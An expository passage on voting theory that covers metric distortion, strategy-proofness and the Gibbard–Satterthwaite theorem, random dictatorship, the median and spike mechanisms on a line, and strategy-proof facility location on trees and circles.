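If everyone votes honestly, voter 3's last choice, b, wins. If voter 3 reports a, c, b instead, a wins, which she prefers. Her honest vote gives c a point, which voter 1 immediately removes. When she gives the point to a, c has no points, so voter 1 removes b's only point.

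This lie does little damage because the three honest rankings treat the candidates symmetrically, so a has the same worst-case ratio as b, at most 3. But in general, the true distances may not fit a false ballot, and then the bound of 3 no longer applies.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only deterministic strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. A dictatorship always elects one fixed voter's favorite among the candidates who can win.

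The space determines which rankings voters can hold. If three candidates stand on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. If they stand at the corners of a triangle in a plane, all six rankings are possible. If the space is unknown, a rule has to allow for every ranking.

A rule with finite distortion must also be *unanimous*, meaning that it elects any candidate whom all voters rank first. If all voters rank c first, they may all be standing at c, in which case their total distance to c is zero and their total distance to any other winner may be large. Every candidate can therefore win, so with three or more candidates the theorem implies that the only strategy-proof rules with finite distortion are dictatorships.

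The proof is short for two voters. Take any strategy-proof and unanimous rule.

1. If x wins, and a voter changes her ballot without moving any candidate from below x to above it, x still wins. Suppose y won instead. If y was above x on the old ballot, a voter who truly held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If y was below x on the old ballot, it is still below x on the new one, and a voter who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.
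2. If both voters rank x above y, y can't win. Otherwise both could move x to the top of their ballots, and by step 1 y would still win, although x would now be everyone's first choice.
3. Let voter 1 rank a first and b second, and let voter 2 rank b first and a second. By step 2, a or b wins. Suppose a wins. If voter 2 now moves a to the bottom of her ballot, b can't become the winner, because she could then have gained by this move when a was truly her second choice. Step 2 rules out everyone else, so a still wins, with voter 2 ranking it last. By step 1, a then wins whatever voter 2 reports, as long as voter 1 ranks it first.
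4. For any other candidate x, pick a third candidate y, different from both x and a, and repeat step 3 with x and y. Either voter 1 can secure x by ranking it first, or voter 2 can secure y. The second is impossible, because voter 1 could rank a first at the same time and both a and y would have to win. So voter 1 can secure every candidate and is a dictator.

Induction on the number of voters extends the result to larger electorates. Step 4 needs a third candidate. With only two, simple majority vote is strategy-proof and has a distortion of 3, the lowest any deterministic rule can achieve.

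### What a dictator costs

Let voter i be the dictator, w her favourite and o the best candidate, and take social cost as a sum. Since she is at least as close to w as to o, the distance between w and o is at most 2d(i, o). Each of the other n − 1 voters is therefore at most 2d(i, o) farther from w than from o, and the dictator herself is no farther. So

$$SC(w)\;\le\;SC(o)+2(n-1)\,d(i,o)\;\le\;(2n-1)\,SC(o)$$

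The last step holds because the dictator's distance to o is part of SC(o). The bound is tight. Suppose a and b are 2 units apart, the dictator is midway between them with a very slight preference for a, and everyone else is at b. Then a wins, with a total distance of 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1, while the total distance to b is 1.

The best distortion of a deterministic strategy-proof rule is therefore exactly 2n − 1 when there are at least three candidates. With three candidates and 1,000 voters, a dictatorship has distortion 1,999, while plurality, which voters can manipulate, has distortion 5. In *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces*, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026) prove that 2n − 1 is also the best a deterministic strategy-proof rule can achieve in a general space when it receives every voter's exact position. They show how to enlarge any space, without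 changing existing distances, to contain a point for every ranking of the candidates.

### Lotteries controlled by one voter or limited to two candidates

Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries in 1977. A voter's ranking doesn't determine which of two lotteries she prefers, so he called a randomised rule strategy-proof only if no voter can gain in expectation, whatever the strength of her preferences. For ranking ballots and an unknown metric, this is the same as being truthful in expectation, because a voter's distances can be any numbers between 1 and 2, and any preference strengths can be rescaled to fit that range.

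The condition is very restrictive. Suppose a voter swaps two candidates, x and y, who are adjacent on her ballot. If she is equally far from both, either ballot is honest, so the two must give her the same expected distance wherever the other candidates are. This is possible only if the swap leaves every other candidate's chance of winning unchanged, so it can only move probability between x and y.

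Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof randomised rule is a lottery, with fixed probabilities, over strategy-proof rules of two kinds:

- *Unilateral* rules use only one voter's ballot. An example is a rule that elects a particular voter's first or second choice, each with probability 1/2.
- *Duple* rules give only two candidates any chance of winning. An example is a majority vote between two fixed candidates, whatever the other candidates' support.

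*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) shows that, among strategy-proof rules, lotteries over dictatorships are best for electing candidates whom many voters rank first, and lotteries over majority votes between two candidates are best for avoiding candidates whom many voters rank last.

One such mixture draws a voter and two candidates at random and elects whichever of the two she prefers. A candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. This randomised version of Borda is strategy-proof, although the ordinary Borda rule isn't. The randomised version isn't unanimous, however. If all voters rank c first among ten candidates, c wins only when it is one of the two drawn, which happens with probability 1/5.

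With three or more candidates, the only rules on Gibbard's list that satisfy unanimity are random dictatorships, which draw the dictator with fixed probabilities. Unanimity requires c to win with certainty when all voters rank c first, so every rule that the lottery might draw has to elect c in that case. A duple rule fails whenever c is not one of its two candidates. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot, so it has to elect c whenever that voter ranks c first, which makes it a dictatorship. As Brandl (2015) notes in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, the only random dictatorship that treats all voters equally draws each voter with probability 1/n.

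The result doesn't depend much on the exact conditions. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) considers rules that may select a whole set of tied candidates, and finds that unanimity and strategy-proofness again leave only random dictatorships. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) lets a candidate win with a small probability even if every voter prefers some other candidate to it. If this probability is at most (1 − ε)/m, where m is the number of candidates, a strategy-proof rule must still act as a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. For example, with ten candidates and a cap of 1%, it must do so with probability at least 90%.

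### The distortion of random dictatorship

Random dictatorship has distortion of at most 3 − 2/n, and the calculation for a single dictator gives the proof almost immediately. If voter i is drawn, the total distance to the winner is at most SC(o) + 2(n − 1)d(i, o). Averaging over all n voters, the expected total is at most

$$SC(o)+\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,SC(o)\;=\;\Big(3-\frac2n\Big)SC(o)$$

Unequal probabilities can't give lower distortion than equal ones. Let p be the largest probability of any voter. Replacing each voter's probability by p in the average shows that the distortion is at most 1 + 2(n − 1)p. For the matching lower bound, put the voter with probability p midway between a and b, barely preferring a, and everyone else at b. The total distance is 2n − 1 to a and 1 to b, so the expected ratio is 1 + 2(n − 1)p. The distortion is therefore 2n − 1 when one voter always decides, and it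 is smallest, at 3 − 2/n, when every voter has probability 1/n. So no strategy-proof rule that uses rankings can guarantee distortion below 3 − 2/n when there are three or more candidates.

Anshelevich and Postl (2017), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, give a more precise upper bound for particular elections. If s is the smallest share of first-place votes among candidates who have any, the distortion is at most 3 − 2s. This bound is highest when some candidate has only one first-place vote. As with Plurality Veto, the bound falls when voters have clear favourites, and it is just under 2 for a large committee that elects one of its own members.

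The lower bound of 3 − 2/n first appeared in *Tight Bounds for Strategyproof Classification* (Meir, Almagor and colleagues, 2011), where experts label data points, such as tumours that may be malignant or benign. A rule then picks one classifier from a limited set, and experts may submit false labels to get one closer to their own opinion. An expert's cost is the share of points on which she disagrees with the classifier, which is a distance. Meir and colleagues show that with three suitable classifiers a strategy-proof rule can use only each expert's ranking of them, so Gibbard's theorem applies. Duple rules fail because the experts may nearly all agree on the third classifier, and the dictator with the largest probability may be nearly indifferent, as in the argument above.

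Feldman and colleagues found a lower bound on distortion in a plane without using Gibbard's theorem. Three candidates stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and three voters rank them a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Some candidate wins with probability at least 1/3, and by symmetry we can assume it is c. Voters 1 and 3 now each swap a and b, which doesn't change c's chance of winning, for the reason given earlier. The rankings become b, a, c; b, c, a; and c, b, a, which fit two voters standing at b and the third midway between b and c. If the midpoint is 1 unit from each, the total distance is 1 to b and 5 to c. Since c still wins with probability at least 1/3, the expected ratio is at least 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5 = 7/3.

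This is the value of 3 − 2/n for three voters. Gibbard's theorem extends the argument to any number of voters, because the plane around a triangle has points for every ranking of the three candidates and for every relative strength of preference. A strategy-proof rule that uses rankings can't guarantee distortion below 3 for all electorates in a plane either.

### The price of honesty for lotteries

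The table compares the best possible distortion for rules that receive rankings of three or more candidates.

| | Voters assumed honest | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | 3 | 2n − 1 |
| Randomised rule | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 | 3 − 2/n |

The lottery by Cai and colleagues has a distortion of at most 2.1248, about 29% lower than the bound for random dictatorship in a large electorate. The lottery is unanimous, because its distortion is finite, and it isn't a random dictatorship, so by Gibbard's theorem some voter can gain by misreporting her ranking. Requiring strategy-proofness raises the best distortion much more for deterministic rules, by an amount that grows with the number of voters, n. Choosing the winner by lottery lowers the best distortion from 3 to a little over 2 when voters are honest, and from 2n − 1 to less than 3 when they may lie.

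Strategy-proofness also makes most of a ranking useless. Random dictatorship uses only the first choice on each ballot, so it can never elect a compromise candidate who is everyone's second choice.

A rule that uses only voters' favourites isn't necessarily strategy-proof, however. The lottery from the previous section gives each candidate a probability proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is its share of first places. If five voters name a, four name b and one names c, then a wins with probability 56.25%, b with 37.5% and c with 6.25%. Suppose the voter who prefers c is 1 unit from c, 1.1 from b and 2 from a. Her expected distance from the winner is 1.6 if she votes honestly. If she names b instead, a and b each win with probability 1/2, and her expected distance falls to 1.55. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would raise her expected distance from 1.54 to 1.55.

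With only two candidates, this lottery gives each a probability proportional to the square of its number of votes. Its distortion is 2, the lowest possible for any rule that uses only rankings. It is also strategy-proof, because an additional vote for a candidate always raises that candidate's chance of winning. So with two candidates, requiring strategy-proofness does not raise the lowest achievable distortion, with or without a lottery.

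### Whether the requirement is too strict

Strategy-proofness rules out every profitable lie, but a real voter rarely knows enough to find one. In the Plurality Veto example, voter 3 gains by reporting a, c, b because voter 2's ballot is b, c, a. If voter 2's ballot were c, b, a, voter 3's favourite, c, would win if she voted honestly, and a would win if she told the same lie. She would need to know voter 2's ranking to tell whether lying would help.

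One response is to require only that voters can't expect to gain by lying, given their beliefs about the other ballots. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) assumes that each voter believes the other ballots are independent draws from the same distribution. If honesty must be best for every such belief, the impossibility persists, and any rule that treats voters equally and meets a weak form of unanimity must be close to random dictatorship. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) avoids this by also assuming that voters don't make very fine distinctions between probabilities.

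Another option is to require strategy-proofness only in elections that have a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, proves that with an odd number of voters, every strategy-proof rule under which each candidate is certain to win in some election is a lottery over dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. On any larger set of elections that is still sufficiently connected, only random dictatorships meet these conditions.

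This extra rule is more attractive than a random dictator, but it doesn't lower the worst case. Suppose 50 of 101 voters stand at o, 2 units from every other candidate, and rank w second. The other 51 voters each have a different favourite, rank w second and o third, and are 1 unit from each of these three and 3 units from the rest. Then w beats o by 51 votes to 50 and beats everyone else by 100 to 1. The total distance is 51 to o, 151 to w and 251 to each of the 51 favourites. A random dictator has an expected total of about 152, so both rules have a ratio of nearly 3, and so does any mixture of them. Giving voters unequal probabilities of being the dictator doesn't help, since the 51 voters may be the ones with the highest probabilities.

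A third approach accepts that voters can manipulate every reasonable rule and asks how much this matters. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, sort earlier measures into the cost, the gain and the frequency of manipulation:

- Finding a successful lie is computationally hard in the worst case for many rules. This is weak protection, because simple methods often find one in practice.
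- Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly measured the gain by how many places on her own ranking a voter can improve the winner. This counts every step as equal, although one step may matter far more to her than another.
- Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved a lower bound on how often voters can manipulate a rule if all rankings are equally likely, which real elections seldom resemble.

Berker and colleagues propose a measure that makes no assumptions about voters' beliefs or strengths of preference. They count how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as she could by lying. The *manipulation leverage* of a rule is this number in the worst case.

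For example, take 101 voters with these rankings, adapted from the same paper.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | b, c, d, a |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 49 | d, c, b, a |

Candidate d wins under both Borda and single transferable vote. If the first voter moves c to the top of her ballot, c wins under either rule, and she prefers c to d. Under Borda, c trails d by 224 points to 225 with her honest ballot, and two extra copies of that ballot would elect c. Under single transferable vote, d still wins after 23 extra copies, and she needs 100 to guarantee a better result than her lie gives her, however ties are broken.

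With m candidates and n voters, Borda has a leverage of m − 2, plurality about n/2, and single transferable vote n − 1. Berker and colleagues also prove a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for leverage. No rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win can guarantee a leverage below m − 2 for electorates of all sizes, so Borda is the best possible among such rules.

Low distortion and low leverage conflict. Suppose more than half of the voters rank candidate a first and a deterministic rule elects someone else. Those voters could be located at a, 2 units from every other candidate, with the remaining share q of voters 1 unit from every candidate. The average distance is q to a and 2 − q to the winner, so the ratio is above 3 because q is below 1/2. Every deterministic rule with distortion 3 must therefore elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Berker and colleagues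 prove that any rule that does this and treats voters equally has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. The bound does not apply to Borda, which can reject a majority's favourite, but Borda's distortion is at least 2m − 1.

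## Strategy-proof rules on a line

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the candidates. On a line, most rankings can't occur, because a voter's ranking changes only where she crosses the midpoint between two candidates. With m candidates there are at most m(m − 1)/2 midpoints, so at most 1 + m(m − 1)/2 rankings are possible. With ten candidates, that is at most 46 of more than 3.6 million rankings. This restriction allows strategy-proof rules that don't depend on a dictator. Among these rules, the best deterministic rule has distortion 3 and the best lottery has distortion 2, for any number of voters and candidates.

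### Single-peaked preferences and the median

A voter's preferences are *single-peaked* along an order of the candidates if she likes the candidates on each side of her favourite less the farther they are from it. Voters on a line who prefer nearer candidates always have such preferences. The earlier proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem fails for these voters because it requires them to move a candidate to the bottom of their ballots, which is impossible if that candidate stands between two others.

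Under the median rule, each voter names her favourite candidate, and the winner is the candidate named by the middle vote when the votes are in order from left to right. If the number of voters is even, the rule uses the left of the two middle votes. Suppose a voter names her true favourite and the winner is to the left of that candidate. Naming the winner or anyone to the winner's right instead would change nothing. Naming someone to the left of the winner could only move the middle vote farther left, away from her favourite. The same argument applies when the winner is to the right of her favourite, so nobody gains by lying.

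Taking the average doesn't have this property. If three people want an office at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, the average is 21, and the first person can bring it down to 18 by asking for 9. The median stays at 20 however low a number she reports.

The median rule needs single-peaked preferences to be strategy-proof. Suppose three voters name the left, centre and right candidates, so the centre wins. If the left candidate's supporter likes the centre candidate least, she can get a result she prefers by naming the right candidate, who then wins with two votes out of three. No position on the line would give her these preferences.

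Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules of this type in 1980. His *generalised medians* add some fixed ballots to the real ones and elect the median of the whole collection. It is common to think of the fixed ballots as the votes of "phantom" voters who never change their minds. Three real voters and two phantoms can produce quite different rules:

- With one phantom at each end of the line, the rule is the ordinary median.
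- With both phantoms at the far left, the leftmost real vote wins.
- With both phantoms at a central candidate b, b wins unless all three voters name candidates on the same side of it. In that case, the vote nearest to b wins.

With n voters and n − 1 phantoms, these are the only rules that are strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences, treat voters equally and never elect a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. If voters may count unequally, a rule can have a different fixed ballot for every group of voters, and some of these rules are dictatorships. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves versions of Moulin's results for any set of at least two options on a line, including a fixed list of candidates.

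Moulin's theorem allows for voters who would rather have a winner three units to their left than one unit to their right. In metric distortion, voters' preferences depend only on distance. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that more rules are strategy-proof for such voters, including generalised medians with jumps. Suppose a town can't build a library between 40 and 100 metres along a street. A rule can take the median of the residents' reported locations and, if it falls in the gap, move it to the nearer edge, so that 60 becomes 40 and 80 becomes 100. A resident at 60 whose location is the median has no reason to lie, because 40 is nearer to her than 100. If she preferred 100, perhaps because the road to 40 is steep, she might be able to get it by reporting 80.

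When there are finitely many candidates on the line, choosing the one nearest the median location gives the same winner as taking the median of the votes, ties aside.

### What fixed candidates cost the median

When the winner may be any point on the line, the median location has the smallest possible total distance. We can show this by pairing the leftmost voter with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. The distances from any point to the two voters in a pair add up to at least the gap between them, and to exactly that gap if the point lies between them. The median location lies between the voters in every pair, and if one voter is left over, the median is that voter's location. Requiring strategy-proofness therefore doesn't increase the total distance in this setting, and the distortion is 1.

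With fixed candidates, the median voter's favourite may be far from her. Suppose the candidates are at 0 and 2. Two voters are at 1 and vote for the candidate at 0, and two are at 2. The median rule elects the candidate at 0, whose total distance is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6, while the other candidate's total is 2, so the ratio is 3. A larger electorate can come close to this ratio without a tied vote. With 51 voters at 1 and 50 at 2, the totals are 151 and 51, a ratio of 2.96.

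The ratio is never above 3. For any rival to the right of the median winner, at least half of the votes are for the winner or a candidate to its left, and those voters are all at least as close to the winner as to the rival. The lemma used for plurality and Condorcet winners then gives a bound of 2/(1/2) − 1 = 3. The same argument applies to rivals on the left.

No deterministic strategy-proof rule, with or without phantoms, can guarantee a ratio below 3, even if voters report their exact locations. Feldman and colleagues prove this with two candidates. If moving one voter without taking her across the midpoint changed the winner, she would gain in one of the two locations by reporting the other, because she is closer to the same candidate in both. The winner under a strategy-proof rule can therefore depend only on which side of the midpoint each voter reports, which is the same information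 as her ranking. In the earlier example with two voters and two candidates, the ratio for a rule that uses only rankings can come arbitrarily close to 3.

### The spike mechanism

Random dictatorship doesn't do much better on a line than elsewhere, as its distortion still approaches 3 in large electorates. But the median does badly when the voters in the middle are nearly indifferent and the rest feel strongly, whereas random dictatorship does badly when a single voter at one end is nearly indifferent and everyone else stands at another candidate, because it may still pick that voter. Feldman and colleagues designed a lottery that avoids both problems.

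A family of two-candidate elections shows how much probability such a lottery can afford to give to each side. Put the candidates at 0 and 2 again. Let j of the n voters stand at 1 and vote for the candidate at 0, and let the others stand at 2. The total distance is j to the candidate at 2 and j + 2(n − j) to the candidate at 0. If the lottery elects the candidate at 0 with probability p, the ratio of the expected total to the best total is

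$$1+\frac{2p\,(n-j)}{j}$$

This is at most 2 exactly when p is at most j/(2(n − j)). The *spike mechanism* gives the leftmost j votes exactly this much probability as long as they are no more than half of the votes, and it does the same for votes counted from the right. If P(j) is the combined probability of the leftmost j votes, then

$$P(j)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{j}{2(n-j)} & \text{if } 0\le j\le n/2\\[2ex]\dfrac32-\dfrac{n}{2j} & \text{if } j>n/2\end{cases}$$

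The rule sorts the votes from left to right, draws the j-th vote with probability P(j) − P(j − 1), and elects the candidate named on it. With four voters, P takes the values 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 and 1, so it draws the four votes with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. The table compares the ratios of three rules when the candidates are at 0 and 2 and the voters at 1 vote for the candidate at 0.

| Voters at 1 | Voters at 2 | Median | Random dictatorship | Spike |
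|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.56 |

In the first row, the total distance is 7 for the candidate at 0 and 1 for the candidate at 2. Spike elects the candidate at 0 with probability 1/6, for an expected total of 7/6 + 5/6 = 2. Random dictatorship elects it with probability 1/4, for an expected total of 2.5. In the second row, the median's choice has three times the lowest total, and spike elects each candidate with probability 1/2.

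Spike does better than the median rule in the worst case, when a rule can't distinguish lukewarm voters from committed ones, but not in every election. In the first row, the median rule is certain to elect the best candidate, while spike might elect a worse one.

In a large electorate, a vote in the middle is about twice as likely to be chosen as it would be under random dictatorship, and a vote at either end is about half as likely. A graph of these probabilities rises to a sharp point in the middle, which gives the mechanism its name. Feldman and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 voters and four candidates who receive, from left to right, 2,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,000 votes. Their chances of winning are 12.5%, 20.8%, 45.2% and 21.4%. The third candidate has the same number of votes as the fourth but is more than twice as likely to win, because the voters in the middle of the electorate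 are among its supporters.

### Why no voter gains by lying to it

A rule that always elects the j-th vote from the left, for some fixed j, is strategy-proof for the same reason as the median. By misreporting, a voter whose favourite is to the right of the winner can only leave the winner where it is or move it farther left, and the reverse holds for a voter whose favourite is to the left. In Moulin's scheme, such a rule corresponds to putting some of the phantoms at the far left and the rest at the far right.

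Spike chooses j at random and applies the corresponding rule. The probabilities depend only on the number of voters, so no ballot can change them. Spike is therefore universally truthful, meaning that a voter has no reason to regret an honest vote even after she learns which j was chosen.

Peters, Roy and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic strategy-proof rules over single-peaked domains*, prove that if the set of possible single-peaked preferences is rich enough, every unanimous strategy-proof lottery rule is a random mixture of deterministic strategy-proof rules. On a line, the mixture can include the median and related rules, not only the dictatorships that Gibbard's theorem allows when every ranking is possible.

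### The proof of distortion 2

The proof by Feldman and colleagues starts from an arbitrary election and simplifies it in stages. If the original election has a ratio above 2, so does each simplified one. The proof relies on one property of the formula, that the leftmost k votes have a combined probability of at most k/(2(n − k)). When k is at most n/2, the probability equals this bound. For larger k, it is smaller by (2k − n)²/(2k(n − k)), which can't be negative. The same bound applies to the rightmost k votes.

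Let o be the best candidate. We move each voter as close to o as she can get without changing her vote. Supporters of o move to o, and supporters of another candidate move to the midpoint between that candidate and its neighbour on the side of o. The votes stay the same, so the lottery does too. Each unit of movement lowers the total distance to o by one unit and the expected total distance to the winner by at most one unit. Subtracting the same amount from both parts of a ratio above 1 raises it, so the ratio of the winner's expected total distance to o's total distance is at least as high as before.

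**Compression.** After tightening, voters stand only at o and at midpoints between neighbouring candidates. Suppose the outermost group on the left consists of k voters at the midpoint between candidates y₁ and y₂, and that there is another midpoint between them and o. These voters now switch their votes from y₁ to y₂ and move to that next midpoint, a distance of s. The total distance to o falls by ks. The expected total distance to the winner falls for two reasons:

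- The movement lowers it by at most ks.
- The switch transfers the probability of y₁ to y₂. If g is the distance between y₁ and y₂, electing y₂ instead of y₁ saves g for each of the other n − k voters, who all stand to the right of y₂. The k voters were equally far from both. The probability in question is at most k/(2(n − k)), so the switch saves at most kg/2. This is less than ks, because the group had to travel g/2 just to reach y₂.

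The expected total therefore falls by at most 2ks. If it is at most twice the best total after the move, it was also at most twice the best total before the move. Repeating this step from both sides leaves voters in at most three places.

**Three groups.** Now L voters stand at the midpoint between o and its left neighbour, C voters stand at o, and R voters stand at the midpoint between o and its right neighbour. Let the two midpoints be β and 1 away from o. The best total is Lβ + R. Electing the left neighbour adds 2β for each of the C + R other voters, and electing the right neighbour adds 2 for each of the L + C others. With the limits on the probabilities, the expected addition is at most

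$$\frac{L}{2(C+R)}\cdot 2\beta\,(C+R)\;+\;\frac{R}{2(L+C)}\cdot 2\,(L+C)\;=\;L\beta+R$$

This equals the best total, so the expected total is at most twice the best. If neither outer group contains more than half of the voters, the ratio is exactly 2. For example, suppose the three candidates are 2 units apart, with two voters midway between the left and centre candidates, five at the centre candidate, and three midway between the centre and right candidates. The centre candidate has the best total, 5. The left candidate wins with probability 1/8 and adds 16 to that total, and the right candidate wins with probability 3/14 and adds 14. The expected addition is 2 + 3 = 5, so the expected total is 10, twice the best.

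A voter at the midpoint between two neighboring candidates could honestly name either. Feldman and colleagues show that the ratio is highest if she names the one farther from o, so the proof assumes that she does.

### Short ballots or honesty

No strategy-proof lottery has distortion below 2 on a line, even if voters report their exact locations. With two candidates, every voter to the left of the midpoint wants the left candidate to have the highest possible probability. If reporting some locations on that side gave the left candidate a higher probability than reporting others, voters at the other locations would misreport. So a strategy-proof lottery can depend only on which side each voter is on. In the earlier example with one voter for each of two candidates, no such lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2.

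Feldman and colleagues also work out the lowest distortion for each type of ballot when voters are honest.

| Ballot | Deterministic, honest voters | Deterministic, strategy-proof | Lottery, honest voters | Lottery, strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-candidate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranking | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Location | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A rule can guarantee a worst-case ratio below 3, or below 2 with a lottery, only if voters report their locations and never lie about them. The best achievable ratio is the same whether the rule must use limited ballots, be strategy-proof, or both. A town that has to worry about dishonest reports therefore can't improve the worst case by asking residents for more than their favourite. If it wants to keep ballots that short, it can use a strategy-proof rule without raising the worst-case ratio.

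The same two-candidate elections are the worst case for single-candidate ballots and for strategy-proof rules. The ballots don't record how close a voter is to the midpoint between the candidates, and a strategy-proof rule can't use that information.

In unknown spaces, the best distortion is 2m − 1 for a deterministic rule that receives only favourites and 3 − 2/n for a strategy-proof lottery. On a line, the rule also knows the order of the candidates, which doesn't exist in a general space. Neither the median nor spike needs the distances between them. Spike even has lower distortion than any lottery can guarantee in unknown spaces when voters honestly report full rankings. Anshelevich and Postl independently found another lottery with distortion 2 on the line, but voters can manipulate it.

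### Groups of voters and the worst-off voter

Strategy-proofness only prevents a single voter from gaining by misreporting, and two voters who coordinate can sometimes gain under spike. Feldman and colleagues give an example for random dictatorship, which is the same rule as spike when there are two voters. The candidates are at −1, 0 and 1, and the voters are at −0.51 and 0.51. If both voters are honest, each outer candidate wins with probability 1/2, and each voter's expected distance from the winner is (0.49 + 1.51)/2 = 1. If both name the candidate at 0, each is 0.51 away from the winner.

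The pair gains only in expectation. If they had known that the coin would pick the left vote, the left voter would have refused to take part, since voting honestly would have put her 0.49 from the winner. Xin Sui and Craig Boutilier proved that rules that elect the vote at a fixed place in the left-to-right order, such as the median, also prevent groups from gaining by lying together. Here, though, the lie helps everyone because it elects the compromise candidate, whom neither voter ranks first.

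The guarantees also change if the aim is to protect the worst-off voter. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) studies the ratio of the largest distance between any voter and the winner to the smallest value any candidate could achieve. On a line, the best ratio for a deterministic strategy-proof rule is again 3, and no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2.

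Any rule that always elects some voter's favourite, even a dictatorship, achieves a ratio of at most 3. Suppose the winner is voter j's favourite, and let o be the best candidate by this measure. Any other voter's distance to the winner is at most the sum of her distance to o, j's distance to o, and j's distance to the winner. None of these three distances is larger than the largest distance from a voter to o, because j is at least as close to the winner as to o.

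A lottery over votes can't improve on this guarantee. Suppose the candidates are at 0.01, 2 and 3.99 and the voters are at 1 and 3. The candidate at 2 is 1 unit from both voters, but each voter is slightly closer to an outer candidate and votes for that one. Whichever vote the lottery draws, one voter is 2.99 units from the winner. A lottery with a better guarantee must be able to elect a candidate nobody voted for, as a generalised median with a phantom at 2 does here.

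## Strategy-proof rules when any point can be chosen

On a line with fixed candidates, the best deterministic strategy-proof rule has distortion 3. If the town can build its library anywhere on the street, choosing the median resident's location minimizes total distance, so the distortion falls to 1. In 2009, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz used this problem, known as facility location, to start the study of how well strategy-proof rules can do without payments.

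When any point can win, a voter's favourite point is her own location, which determines her ranking of all the points. Ballots that give a favourite, a location or a ranking therefore carry the same information, and a rule can always find the best point if voters are honest. Any distortion above 1 in this setting comes from requiring strategy-proofness, and its size depends on the shape of the space.

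### Random dictatorship in any space

Random dictatorship has distortion of at most 2 − 2/n with n voters, whatever the space. If it draws voter i, the winner is her location, and every other voter j is at most d(j, o) + d(i, o) from it, where o is the best point. Averaging over the draw gives an expected total of at most

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\big(d(j,o)+d(i,o)\big)\;=\;\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,SC(o)\;=\;\Big(2-\frac2n\Big)SC(o)$$

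because each voter's distance to o appears 2(n − 1) times in the double sum. The bound is exact when n − 1 voters stand at o and one stands elsewhere, at distance D. The total is D if the rule draws one of the n − 1 and (n − 1)D if it draws the other voter, which averages to (2 − 2/n)D.

With fixed candidates, the distortion bound for random dictatorship rises from 2 − 2/n to 3 − 2/n. The rule elects the candidate nearest to the drawn voter i instead of her location, and this candidate may be as far from her as the optimal candidate o. That can add d(i, o) to every voter's distance. Summed over all voters and averaged over the draw, the added distance is SC(o), which raises the bound by exactly 1. A fixed dictator also has lower distortion when any point can win, n − 1 instead of 2n − 1.

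### Trees

A tree is a network of roads without loops. You can find its median by starting anywhere and walking towards any branch that contains more than half of the voters, until no branch does. Moving a small distance s from there brings at most half of the voters closer by s and takes the rest s farther away, so no other point has a smaller total distance to the voters.

As on a line, the median is strategy-proof because a voter who misreports can only leave it in place or move it onto another branch, away from her. For an even number of voters, a phantom vote at a fixed point breaks ties.

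The median may be a point that nobody reported. Suppose n roads of equal length meet at a square and one voter lives at the far end of each. The square is one road length from everybody, and each home is two road lengths from every other home. As Meir (2019) notes in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle*, any rule that picks only reported locations therefore has distortion of at least 2 − 2/n on such a network, even if voters are honest.

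### Circles

A circle has no middle, so the median doesn't work there. Suppose three people are choosing a daily meeting time on a 24-hour clock, and their favourite times are 00:00, 11:00 and 21:00. These times divide the clock into arcs of 11, 10 and 3 hours. With three voters, the total distance is smallest at the favourite that isn't an end of the longest arc. Here that is 21:00, with a total of 13 hours. If the first voter claims to prefer 02:00, the arcs become 9, 10 and 5 hours, and 02:00 appears to be the best time. The meeting is then 2 hours from her true favourite instead of 3, and the true total rises to 16 hours.

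James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2002 that every deterministic strategy-proof rule on a circle is a dictatorship if every point can win. In a larger network that contains a loop, one voter still decides whenever all the voters are on the loop. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, use this to prove a lower bound. They put that voter at one point of the loop and everyone else at another. The rule picks her point, so the distortion is n − 1, which grows with the number of voters n even if the network has only one loop.

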